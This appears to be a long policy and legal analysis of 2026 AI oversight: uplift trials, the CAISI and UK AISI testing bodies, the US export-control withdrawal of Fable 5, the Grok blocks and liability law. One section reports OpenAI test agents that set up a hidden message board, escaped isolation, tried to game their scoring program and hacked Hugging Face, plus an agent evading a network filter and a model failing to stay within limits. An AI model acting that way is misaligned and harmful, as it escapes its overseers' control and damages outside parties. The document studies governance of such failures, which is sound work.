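The best evidence on how well a model's test scores predict what people can do with its help comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Over the summer of 2025, participants worked in a laboratory on tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models of the time already did well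 on written biology tests, so one might have expected the group using them to do clearly better.

Only four people (5.2%) in the group with the models completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without. The people with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the data, they estimated that a model made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range extends from a success rate about a quarter lower with the models to one more than twice as high.

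It is too early to be reassured by the trial, because so few people finish such work that a study of this size could easily miss an important effect. The researchers would have needed roughly 430 people in each group to reliably detect a rise from 5% to 10% in the share who finish. The result also applies only to novices using models from mid-2025. Companies had released stronger models before the paper came out, and a trained biologist might benefit more or less than a novice. Still, the trial is a good reason not to treat a high score on biology questions as proof that a model would help a beginner make a weapon.

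### What no model test measures

An official deciding whether to pull a model wants to know how much harm the withdrawal would prevent. That harm is roughly the number of attackers who would use the model, times the extra chance of success it gives each of them, times the damage a successful attack would do. Model tests mainly help estimate the extra chance of success. If officials know that chance to within a factor of two but know the number of attackers only to within a factor of a hundred, more testing will barely improve the estimate of harm prevented.

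It is the job of police and intelligence agencies to find out how many attackers there are and what they intend. Developers can see some of this in their logs, but only for people who use their own model.

The damage an attack does depends on how ready the defenders are. The same attack might fail against a bank but shut down a small water company that hasn't updated its software for years. Readiness also changes with budgets and staffing. MeriTalk reports that in November Senate appropriators proposed more than $60 million for critical hires at the cybersecurity agency CISA, and that Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the agency to have the staff to help defend hospitals, water systems and electric grids. If these efforts succeed, the same model will become less dangerous without any change to its safeguards.

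The estimate also leaves out what people lose while the model is offline. A capability test can show that a model is good at repairing software, but not how many people were relying on it when it was withdrawn or what they would use instead. The company has usage records, and its customers know how an interruption affects them. Defenders' losses could be large enough to change the decision, because attackers can exploit a bug that stays unrepaired for three weeks.

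### The agencies that do the testing

UK AISI is much better equipped than the other institute. AISI says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts AISI's whole workforce at roughly 100, including some from the intelligence agencies, and reports that it works with Britain's national security agencies on emerging threats. Its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

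CAISI's funding has stayed at $10 million a year since fiscal 2024, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. It also says UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, which would mean CAISI has perhaps 30 people. CAISI's staff includes Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work on OpenAI's language models, and many in Washington consider the team one of the most technically capable in government. But Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that it is hard to recruit people who could earn far more in industry. Republican congressman Jay Obernolte has sponsored a bill to give CAISI $20 million a year, though he thinks it needs closer to $100 million.

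Classification also limits the work. CAISI's job is to lead unclassified evaluations and coordinate with the intelligence agencies, according to NIST's web page for the center under its new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Executive Order 14409 set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability and assigned it to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. The government could therefore withdraw a company's model partly because of a classified score that the company had no right to see, with CAISI's unclassified work playing little part.

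Something like that may have happened in June. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, was briefed on what the model could do. Those tests apparently had little influence on the order. Transformer doesn't say whether they covered Amazon's jailbreak, so its report doesn't show what Kessler meant when he pointed Congress to CAISI. No one in the federal government is legally required to listen to CAISI, and UK AISI has no regulatory powers either. Transformer nonetheless considers UK AISI more influential, because its staff send findings directly to regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre.

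### The restrictions on CAISI

On 9 June, the day Fable 5 came out, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. The pause was to last while the government put the new executive order into effect, according to Gizmodo's account of the report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. US Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House on 26 June asking it to let CAISI publish its research as far as possible, since other researchers and companies build on it.

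The halt was partial. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July and its joint evaluation of Kimi K3 with UK AISI a week later. In November it released guidance on AI incidents and the draft on measuring uplift. The Associated Press therefore overstated the halt when it wrote in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". But both July assessments concern Chinese models, and CAISI doesn't appear to have published anything similar on an American model since June. The public can read how well GLM-5.2's safeguards held up in government tests, but has no such account for Fable 5, which the government took off the market.

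Even the reports on Chinese models may have become narrower. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained in August that CAISI no longer publishes its findings on propaganda and censorship in these models, although the administration's AI plan calls for such evaluations. He asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick to explain this, as well as the blocked reports and the turnover of directors.

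In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over the centre. Press accounts attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Fall replaced him and resigned in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, would also run CAISI until the department named a successor, which it expected to do within weeks. In November the centre still had no permanent head.

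By then, two former officials told the Associated Press, the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings, while others think the centre might gain attention and money from being closer to the president. Outsiders now have less reason to treat a CAISI finding as independent. Anthropic's supporters could have cited Burns's removal to question a finding that Fable 5 was dangerous, and others could have attributed a reassuring finding to the pressure to help American AI companies.

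### Dependence on the company

Both institutes rely on voluntary agreements for early access. CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the section of its website that described the new agreements and gave no explanation.

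Testers need the company's logs as well as versions of the model without classifiers. The logs are the only record of whether anyone used a jailbreak before the testers heard about it. Anthropic's logs for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ordinarily go back only 30 days, so the evidence may be gone if officials wait longer than that to ask for it.

In a dispute, the company under investigation controls much of the evidence. It can affect the result without lying, by choosing which version of the model to send, how long the testers may use it and how much to explain about its defences. A testing body that depends on goodwill might also hesitate to publish a harsh finding about a company whose next model it wants to see. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators a legal right to see the evidence on which a decision to stop an AI system must rest. That would remove the need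 for goodwill, but agencies would still need people who can interpret the evidence.

A legal right of access wouldn't give testers more time either. Anyone could download GLM-5.2 when it came out on 16 June, but CAISI didn't finish its full assessment until 8 July, 22 days later, and took another nine days to publish it. An assessment of that length starting on 12 June would have ended on 4 July, after Fable 5 had returned to the market. Testers can shorten the work by studying a model before its release, as CAISI and UK AISI did with Fable 5, but a new jailbreak raises questions they could not have prepared for. They have to reproduce it before they can see how far it extends, and they can't test a repair until the company has built one.

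The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer introduced in November with the Republican Mike Lawler, is another sign of how long lawmakers think a serious review takes. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing it, along with information about its training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, whereas in June the government acted three days after the release.

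### What governments know that companies don't

Defenders of the June order can reply that these objections underrate the government's abilities. Intelligence agencies may know things that Anthropic can't learn from its own tests, such as that a particular group is trying to get hold of a model or that a weakness in an important network remains unrepaired. CAISI can also examine the models of several competing companies, including ones not yet on sale, so it can check whether a jailbreak affects the whole industry. The government also doesn't lose sales when it finds a problem. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and the clearances to take over this role.

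This is a good argument for involving the state. Intelligence can also help fill the gaps described above by providing some information about who the attackers are and how prepared the defenders are. For example, if officials acted on evidence that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, no test of Fable 5 could have confirmed or refuted it. But intelligence can be wrong, and if an agency shows it to nobody outside, a company engineer can't point out that a suspicious account belongs to a known customer.

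Access to several companies' models helps only if someone uses it. In June, CAISI had agreements with five developers and was well placed to repeat Anthropic's comparison, but no such result is public.

### The choices that remain political

Even with months of testing, full logs and reliable intelligence, officials would still have to decide how likely a serious attack must be to justify withdrawing a model. On a simple view, they should withdraw it if the probability that withdrawal would prevent an attack, multiplied by the harm of the attack, is greater than the harm of the withdrawal. Two officials who accept every test result could still disagree, because one who thinks the attack would be 100 times as bad as a needless withdrawal would act at a probability of 1%, while one who thinks it would be ten times as bad would wait until 10%.

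Those ratios depend on whose losses count. A British hospital's patients cannot vote in the United States, and the Commerce Department may reasonably give more weight to an attack on an American power grid than to the hospital's loss of a diagnostic tool. It may or may not give weight to keeping American companies ahead of Chinese ones. Lawmakers are considering whether to move CAISI to another department, such as Energy or State, partly because Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety. Where they put CAISI will affect which harms its leaders are used to thinking about.

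Testing also cannot settle what should happen when the evidence is incomplete, as it nearly always will be. Under Gottheimer's bill, a company could release its model if the government failed to finish its review on time, so a slow review would leave the public exposed to any dangers it had not yet found. In June, the models stayed offline during testing, so the delay fell on Anthropic and its customers instead.

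## Other safeguard failures in 2026 and who acted on them

The June order was one of several decisions in 2026 about AI systems whose controls had failed or seemed likely to fail. In January, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In June, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back its next model. In July, OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Over the next four months, OpenAI made most of the decisions to stop anything.

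| Case | What failed | What the public could see | Who acted, and how fast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, January | The image tool undressed real people on request | The images themselves | Three governments, within about two weeks of the first wide press attention | Blocks of 5 to 22 days; X restricted the tool |
| GPT-5.6, June | Nothing yet; officials feared misuse for hacking | Very little | The White House asked and OpenAI complied, before general release | General release on 9 July |
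| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI's containment and monitoring of agents under test | Nothing during the attack; detailed reports in August | Hugging Face, in about two and a half days; OpenAI announced a training pause five weeks later | OpenAI tightened controls and found more incidents |
| Australian government sites, June | The same controls | Nothing for months | OpenAI, which learned of it in August and told the government in September | Now part of California's lawsuit |
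| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The model's obedience to limits, in internal tests | Press reports about the tests | OpenAI, before release | Release shelved |
| US Federal Trade Commission probe | Under investigation at several companies | Confirmation that the probe exists | The commission; confirmed on 30 September | An open inquiry |
| California's lawsuit, November | Allegedly, OpenAI's testing and its safety claims | A public complaint | The state attorney general, four months after the Hugging Face attack | No ruling yet |

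### The Grok blocks

Grok had hardly any safeguards against making sexualised images of real people, so users didn't have to break them. A user could reply to a woman's photo on X with a request to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Dataconomy cites analyses by the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which counted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in late December and January. Some of the images showed children. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the Indonesian government found no effective guardrails to stop people from making pornographic images of real Indonesians.

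Indonesia blocked Grok on Saturday 10 January and Malaysia followed the next day. They were the first countries to do so, according to Berry (2026), in *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*. Newswav's *MCMC temporarily restricts access to Grok AI in Malaysia* (2026) reports that Malaysia's communications regulator first sent the companies notices on 3 and 8 January, demanding effective technical safeguards. X replied on 7 and 9 January, but it relied mainly on users to report bad images. The regulator considered this insufficient because it did not address the tool's design, and said Grok would stay restricted until effective safeguards were in place. The notices cited a 1998 communications law, so Malaysia needed no new AI law (TechNode Global, 2026).

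X first limited image generation to paying subscribers, which the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called "insulting". By 15 January X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026), the British regulator, welcomed this but continued the formal investigation it had opened three days earlier. Britain did not block Grok, but the Philippines blocked it on 16 January, after X had announced its fix.

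The three governments accepted different kinds of proof before they restored access:

- The Philippines lifted its block on 21 January. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) quotes an official at the country's cybercrime centre, who said that his agency had checked the safeguards and was satisfied.
- Malaysia lifted its restriction on 23 January, two days after a meeting with X. In Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026), the regulator says that X had confirmed the measures, which suggests that it relied largely on the company's word.
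- Indonesia restored access on 1 February, after X made a written commitment. Officials planned to test the changes afterwards and threatened to suspend Grok again if they found violations, according to The Independent's *Indonesia lets Elon Musk's Grok back online under tight supervision*. ContentAsia had reported on 26 January that Grok was already back in Indonesia, which seems to have been premature.

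Outsiders could judge these blocks much more easily than the June order. Anyone could look at the images, and Malaysia had named the law, given the company eight days' warning and said what would end the restriction. Trajano (2026) points out in *Grok* that the governments could move quickly because they had experience of blocking pornography and gambling sites, but warns that separate national bans may push harmful content into less regulated places or lead users to get round the restrictions.

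A national block limits access to a model without changing the model itself. X tightened Grok's safeguards within days, but it was also facing public outrage and threats from several other governments, so it is hard to say how much the blocks contributed. Even after the change, people could still make such images with Grok's separate website and app.

### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

The White House asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 before most of the public had the model, and no safeguard had failed. Perez writes that OpenAI complied under protest. The news came out on 26 June, and OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July. The request relied on OpenAI's voluntary testing agreement because Executive Order 14409 expressly does not authorise mandatory approval before release.

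OpenAI could in principle have refused. But the same government had taken a competitor's product offline two weeks earlier, so the company was probably less free to refuse than the word "voluntary" implies. The delay had one clear advantage over the June order, because customers did not yet rely on the model.

It is unclear whether the delay made anyone safer. It was reportedly prompted by concern about cybersecurity, but without published test results from before and after, outsiders can't tell what improved. AI Frontiers reported a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, which shows that the model's safeguards could still be broken despite the delay.

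### OpenAI's agents and its own pauses

In July, OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could hack with some of their safeguards reduced. Perez describes how about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, set up their own message board, reached the open internet and tried to get around the program that scored them. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

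A power to withdraw released models would not have helped here, because the model was not on the market. The controls that failed were meant to keep a test inside OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has admitted it did not monitor the agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

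Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. The pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in another training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that within days OpenAI had stopped that run and announced a pause on all other training and testing of its most capable models, and on any use of those models with tools.

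OpenAI reacted faster the second time, and both pauses must have been expensive. But no law required either pause, and OpenAI decided what each one covered and when it would end.

On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI held the model back without a government order, giving up or at least postponing income from a major product. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on general sale about seven weeks later. Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI had fixed the fault by then or had decided that it could manage the risk.

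California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The sites apparently included a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reportedly learned of the access in August and told the Australian government in September. That left at least two months in which Australian officials could not look for missing data or close the security gap, unless they had noticed the intrusion themselves.

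### The investigators arrive

On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents, which CAISI cannot do. But a dangerous system can stay in use during an investigation.

California went further and sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), and filed the suit on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment,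 and that it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

The state claims that OpenAI broke the law on unfair competition, partly by misleading people about how safely it tested its models. It also claims that the testing is a public nuisance, which in California means something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

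The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK stresses that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. California wants a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalty would be $200,000 for each of the two named defendants, trivial for a company of this size. The court could count violations differently, but the state probably has more leverage through its other demands. It wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

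OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI has a point, since Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. But neither company is known to have had an incident as large as the one at Hugging Face.

### How far the cases can be generalised

The seven cases show that a government with no special AI law can block a chatbot within days, and that a company can withhold a major model because of its own tests. They don't show how often either happens. They also don't show whether states or companies make better decisions, because nobody knows what would have happened if the other had been in charge.

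Five of the seven cases involve only OpenAI, so they may reflect that company more than the industry. OpenAI also published a good deal about its failures, and a company that disclosed nothing would look better. The list cannot include failures that nobody noticed or that companies fixed privately.

Perez has a much larger sample of about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. Two language models from different companies classified them under rules fixed in advance, and Perez kept 1,213 for the analysis. In roughly 80% of these, nobody stopped the system. Where someone could have stopped it but didn't, the missing element was mostly legal authority for harms involving information, money or society at large, and mostly the technical means for physical harms and AI agents.

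The larger sample has some of the same problems, because only known incidents can be classified, and two language models may make the same mistakes. Still, its pattern fits the cases above. Malaysia had the legal power to restrict Grok and used it. In July, even an official with complete legal authority over OpenAI could not have halted the agents without knowing they had escaped, and OpenAI did not know either.

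### Whether a state backstop makes companies careless

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear some of the consequences. If a company expects government testers to catch dangerous flaws, it may spend less on finding them itself. It might also release a model earlier if it assumes officials will step in when something goes wrong.

This argument assumes that state action costs the company little. But a withdrawal can be very costly, and the threat of one should then encourage better safeguards to the extent that they make a withdrawal less likely. Suppose a withdrawal would cost a company *W*, and officials would order one with probability *a* if the safeguards were weak and *b* if they were strong. The threat then makes strong safeguards worth an extra *W*(*a* − *b*) to the company.

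For example, if a withdrawal costs a company $500 million and strong safeguards reduce its probability from 20% to 5%, the safeguards save the company an expected $75 million. If officials are just as likely to withdraw a well-protected model, the safeguards save it nothing, so even a severe penalty does little to improve safety when it is imposed almost at random.

The Grok blocks did reasonably well by this measure. Malaysia told X which safeguards were missing and restored access once X said it had added them. The June order did worse, because the Commerce Department pulled a model whose safeguards its own testers had reportedly praised. Other companies could reasonably conclude that good relations with the White House would protect them better than an effective classifier would.

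None of these cases shows a company cutting its safeguards because it expected the government to make up for them. There is better evidence of companies sharing the blame with the government. Anthropic defended Fable 5 partly by pointing to the government's own testing, and Lutnick later wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model. Anthropic could cite that statement if someone used Fable 5 to do serious damage.

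Approving a model may also make the agency slower to act on a new report, because officials who have publicly called the model safe will find it embarrassing to say a month later that it isn't.

### Whether it discourages reporting

A company that finds a flaw in its own model has to decide whether to tell the government. Suppose a report leads to a withdrawal with probability *r*. If the company stays silent, officials discover the flaw anyway with probability *d*, and they then withdraw the model and add a penalty *F* for hiding it. A company that cared only about money would report the flaw if

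*rW* < *d*(*W* + *F*).

If every report leads to a withdrawal (*r* = 1) and officials discover one hidden flaw in five (*d* = 0.2), reporting is better than concealment only if the penalty for concealment is more than four times the cost of the withdrawal. If only one report in ten leads to a withdrawal, at the same discovery rate, reporting is better even without a penalty. If every report leads to a withdrawal but officials discover half of all hidden flaws, the penalty only has to exceed the cost of one withdrawal.

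Companies also care about their reputations and about the people who might get hurt, so the formula is only a rough guide. But the June events probably discouraged companies from reporting jailbreaks to the government. Amazon's chief executive mentioned one to officials, and a day later a company in which Amazon had invested billions lost its newest product. The next investor with a similar finding may tell only the developer.

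California's lawsuit could have a similar effect. The state drew partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, and the figure of more than 80 losses of control came from the company's answers to the attorney general. A company lawyer might take this as a reason to disclose less. However, the state also criticizes OpenAI in the complaint for withholding details and for answering subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", so disclosing less carries legal risk too.

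California is considering proposals from an expert panel appointed by the governor, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel would cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. It would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, which should make hidden flaws more likely to come out. But the panel also wants the state to be able to shut down dangerous systems when companies refuse to act. That power could undermine the reporting rule if companies expected a quick report to lead to a shutdown.

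### Leaving the decision to the company

A company can stop its own model faster than anyone else can, but it also loses the most money by doing so, so several companies have written down in advance when they would pause. Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic scored highest with 34%.

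Much of the weakness is in vague wording. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and they often leave unclear who makes the final decision. Several judge their own risk relative to their competitors', so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking a promise. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. The assessment measures written commitments, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest.

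Anthropic, the company with the best score, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, which was one of its most important commitments. In February 2026, four months before the dispute over Fable 5, it dropped that pledge from its policy. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. Its reasoning is understandable, because a careful company that pauses alone may lose ground to a careless one. But a pledge that applies only when the company is well ahead gives the public little protection in a close race.

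A law can make such pledges harder to break. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. What counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The statute may encourage vague frameworks, since a company can't easily violate a promise to consider something.

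After July, OpenAI paused training twice and shelved a model, although no regulator had ordered it to. This is the best argument for trusting companies, but OpenAI was under heavy public pressure. The FTC and California were investigating by September, and the Hugging Face attack had made news around the world. A company might be less cautious about a flaw that nobody else has heard of.

Outside auditors can help, but they have a related problem when they are hired by the company they audit. Rif Saurous of the testing organisation METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs to get more work.

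A different objection is that model companies don't suffer most of the damage when things go wrong. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, calls this "authority without consequence". He accepts that developers should have a strong say over whether a very capable model is safe to release. But he thinks the hospital, bank or other organisation using a model should have the final say over important actions the model takes in its work, because that organisation understands the context and must answer for the outcome. Wang is also promoting his own control system based on this idea. His proposal makes sense for customers, but it would not have protected Hugging Face. The agents that attacked it were part of OpenAI's own test, so there was no customer to approve or refuse their actions. The main options for such a victim are rules that prevent the attack and the right to compensation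 after it.

### How liability and regulation fit together

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens, while regulation sets requirements beforehand. Economists who study law have compared the two for decades. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Steven Shavell (1984) identified four factors that determine which works better.

The first is knowledge of the risks and the cost of reducing them. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which is sensible if the company understands both better than a regulator does. AI developers usually know more than a regulator about their own safeguards, but not always about the attackers.

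The second is whether the company could pay for all the harm it might cause. If a cyberattack would do $10 billion of damage and the developer has only $2 billion, a safeguard that makes the attack one percentage point less likely is worth $100 million to society but saves the company at most $20 million in expected damages. If the safeguard costs $50 million, a company that considers only its liability won't buy it, but a regulator could require it.

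The third is the chance that the company never faces a lawsuit. Hugging Face stopped the July attack without knowing where it came from, and might never have known whom to sue if OpenAI had not traced the agents. If victims identify and sue the developer half the time, the safeguard in the example saves the company only $10 million. The fourth is administrative cost. Courts handle only cases in which someone sues, whereas a regulator has to check every company, including the careful ones.

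For AI, developers' knowledge and the cost of inspections favour liability, while the possible scale of harm and the difficulty of tracing it favour regulation. In a second paper from the same year, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell argues that using both is generally best. The regulator sets a minimum that every company must meet. It can't know each company's risks in detail, so the minimum will be too low for some of them, but the threat of liability gives those companies a reason to do more.

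*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Companies often can't predict how much care a court will consider sufficient, which can lead them to take too little. A minimum standard corrects for that. AI companies face this uncertainty because courts have hardly begun to say what reasonable care means for a model that can hack.

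The combination works less well if meeting the government's standard protects a company from lawsuits. Shavell pointed out that companies would then have no reason to do more than the minimum. If Lutnick's approval of Fable 5 shielded Anthropic from claims over a later attack, the company would gain less from looking for flaws that CAISI had missed.

Companies can fairly object that holding them liable would be harsh if they had followed official instructions exactly. A court could treat a government test as evidence that the company took care, and still ask what else the company knew and could have done. Anthropic would then get some credit for the classifier that CAISI tested before Fable 5 returned, but would still be responsible if its own logs had shown an attack that CAISI could not have seen.

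## Whether the law allowed it and what courts can review

No court ruled on the June order. The Commerce Department relied on export laws that deal mainly with goods, designs and software leaving the country, but when a customer in Paris asks Fable 5 a question, the model stays on its server. Lawyers disagree about whether those laws apply to such a customer. The same laws leave judges little room to intervene.

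### What counts as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian products that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets out the details in the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and "technology". The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. For example, the design drawings for a jet engine are technology, even if they exist only as an email attachment.

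An ordinary export means sending or taking an item out of the United States. The rules also cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country. A deemed export, the kind that affected Anthropic's foreign employees, happens when a foreigner receives controlled technology inside the United States. Green-card holders don't count as foreigners for this purpose. Lutnick's letter covered all these kinds of transaction, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

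Most exports need no licence. BIS requires one for particular items, buyers, countries and uses, and it normally adds requirements by publishing a rule. It can also require a licence for a transaction by privately sending one company an is-informed letter, which takes effect immediately and without public comment. Rozenshtein notes that the department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

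Each wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If prosecutors had counted every foreign user's session with Fable 5 as a separate violation, keeping the model available for even one weekend could have been ruinous. Anthropic therefore had good reason to comply even if it thought the order was unlawful.

### Weights, outputs and access

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have been trying to control: the model's weights (its parameters), the answers it produces, and access to the running model.

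The weights fit export law best. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run their own copy of the model, so sending them to a foreign laboratory looks much like sending a design. The Biden administration put the weights of advanced models on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule that May. A control on weights would not have reached nearly everyone the June order affected, because users of a hosted model never receive its weights. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

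Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answer could itself be "technology" if it contains information someone needs to develop or use an item the rules already cover, such as software for cyberattacks. This theory comes closest to what worried officials, but it would not cover answers without such information, such as a summary of a rental contract. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises two further problems. First, Lutnick named the models but did not specify any dangerous answers or the controlled items they would help to develop. Second, he restricted access to answers that the model had not yet written, although BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release of it.

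On this theory, the legality of the order depends partly on the safeguards. If Fable 5's filters reliably block dangerous answers, foreign users never receive controlled information, and the government can defend a ban on all foreign use only as a precaution. It would then need to show that the filters were inadequate, which Anthropic and the officials were disputing on 12 June.

The order cut off access to the running model, but controlling that access has the weakest legal support. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software in the cloud is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and they were still on the bureau's website in June. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that "merely seeing an item briefly" does not necessarily release the technology in it.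 Fable 5 users see even less, because the weights, architecture and source code stay hidden. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an exchange with the model as a release.

The essay also mentions an exception for software that is already widely available to the public, which creates a problem for the department. If using Fable 5 amounts to receiving it, Anthropic had arguably released it to the public three days before the letter arrived. If it doesn't, Anthropic exported nothing to its users. The exception would not cover Mythos 5, which only approved partners could use.

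### The two provisions in the letter

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The power suits a new kind of AI model fairly well, because it isn't tied to particular countries and the section's examples of interim controls include informing a person that a licence is required.

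The procedural difficulty is that the power applies to technologies the government has identified through a process that includes other agencies and public comment. In the letter that Rep. Liccardo's office published, four House members asked Lutnick whether his department had done this for the two models and, if not, why it thought it could skip the process. Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that is-informed letters need no interagency review. That may be true of is-informed letters in general, but it does not settle whether this statute requires the process.

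The second ground was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, on military intelligence. It lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, or serve their purposes. The countries include China, Russia and Venezuela.

A hospital in Manchester has no obvious connection with any of them, yet the order covered it and every other foreign person in the world. Lutnick also did not explain what military intelligence services might do with the models. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the claim of risk some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using this provision to impose a worldwide licence requirement regardless of country or use. The department gave the same justification when Lutnick withdrew the controls, referring to the bureau's evaluation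 of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

### The government's best case

The government can defend the worldwide scope on the practical ground that a restriction limited to the listed countries would have been easy to evade. A Chinese intelligence officer could open a Fable 5 account through a front company in Singapore or route his traffic through Germany, and Anthropic could not check his nationality. The regulation covers diversion as well as direct sales because buyers use intermediaries. The risk of evasion is a reasonable argument for strict identity checks on foreign customers, but a weaker one for cutting off employees whose identity and nationality Anthropic already knew.

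Loveless, who practises export law, finds the government's case persuasive in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Loveless argues that it makes sense to stop the possible export first and settle the technical argument later, because the government can't take back a dangerous capability once a foreign user has obtained it. Loveless adds that export law has always covered intangible technology.

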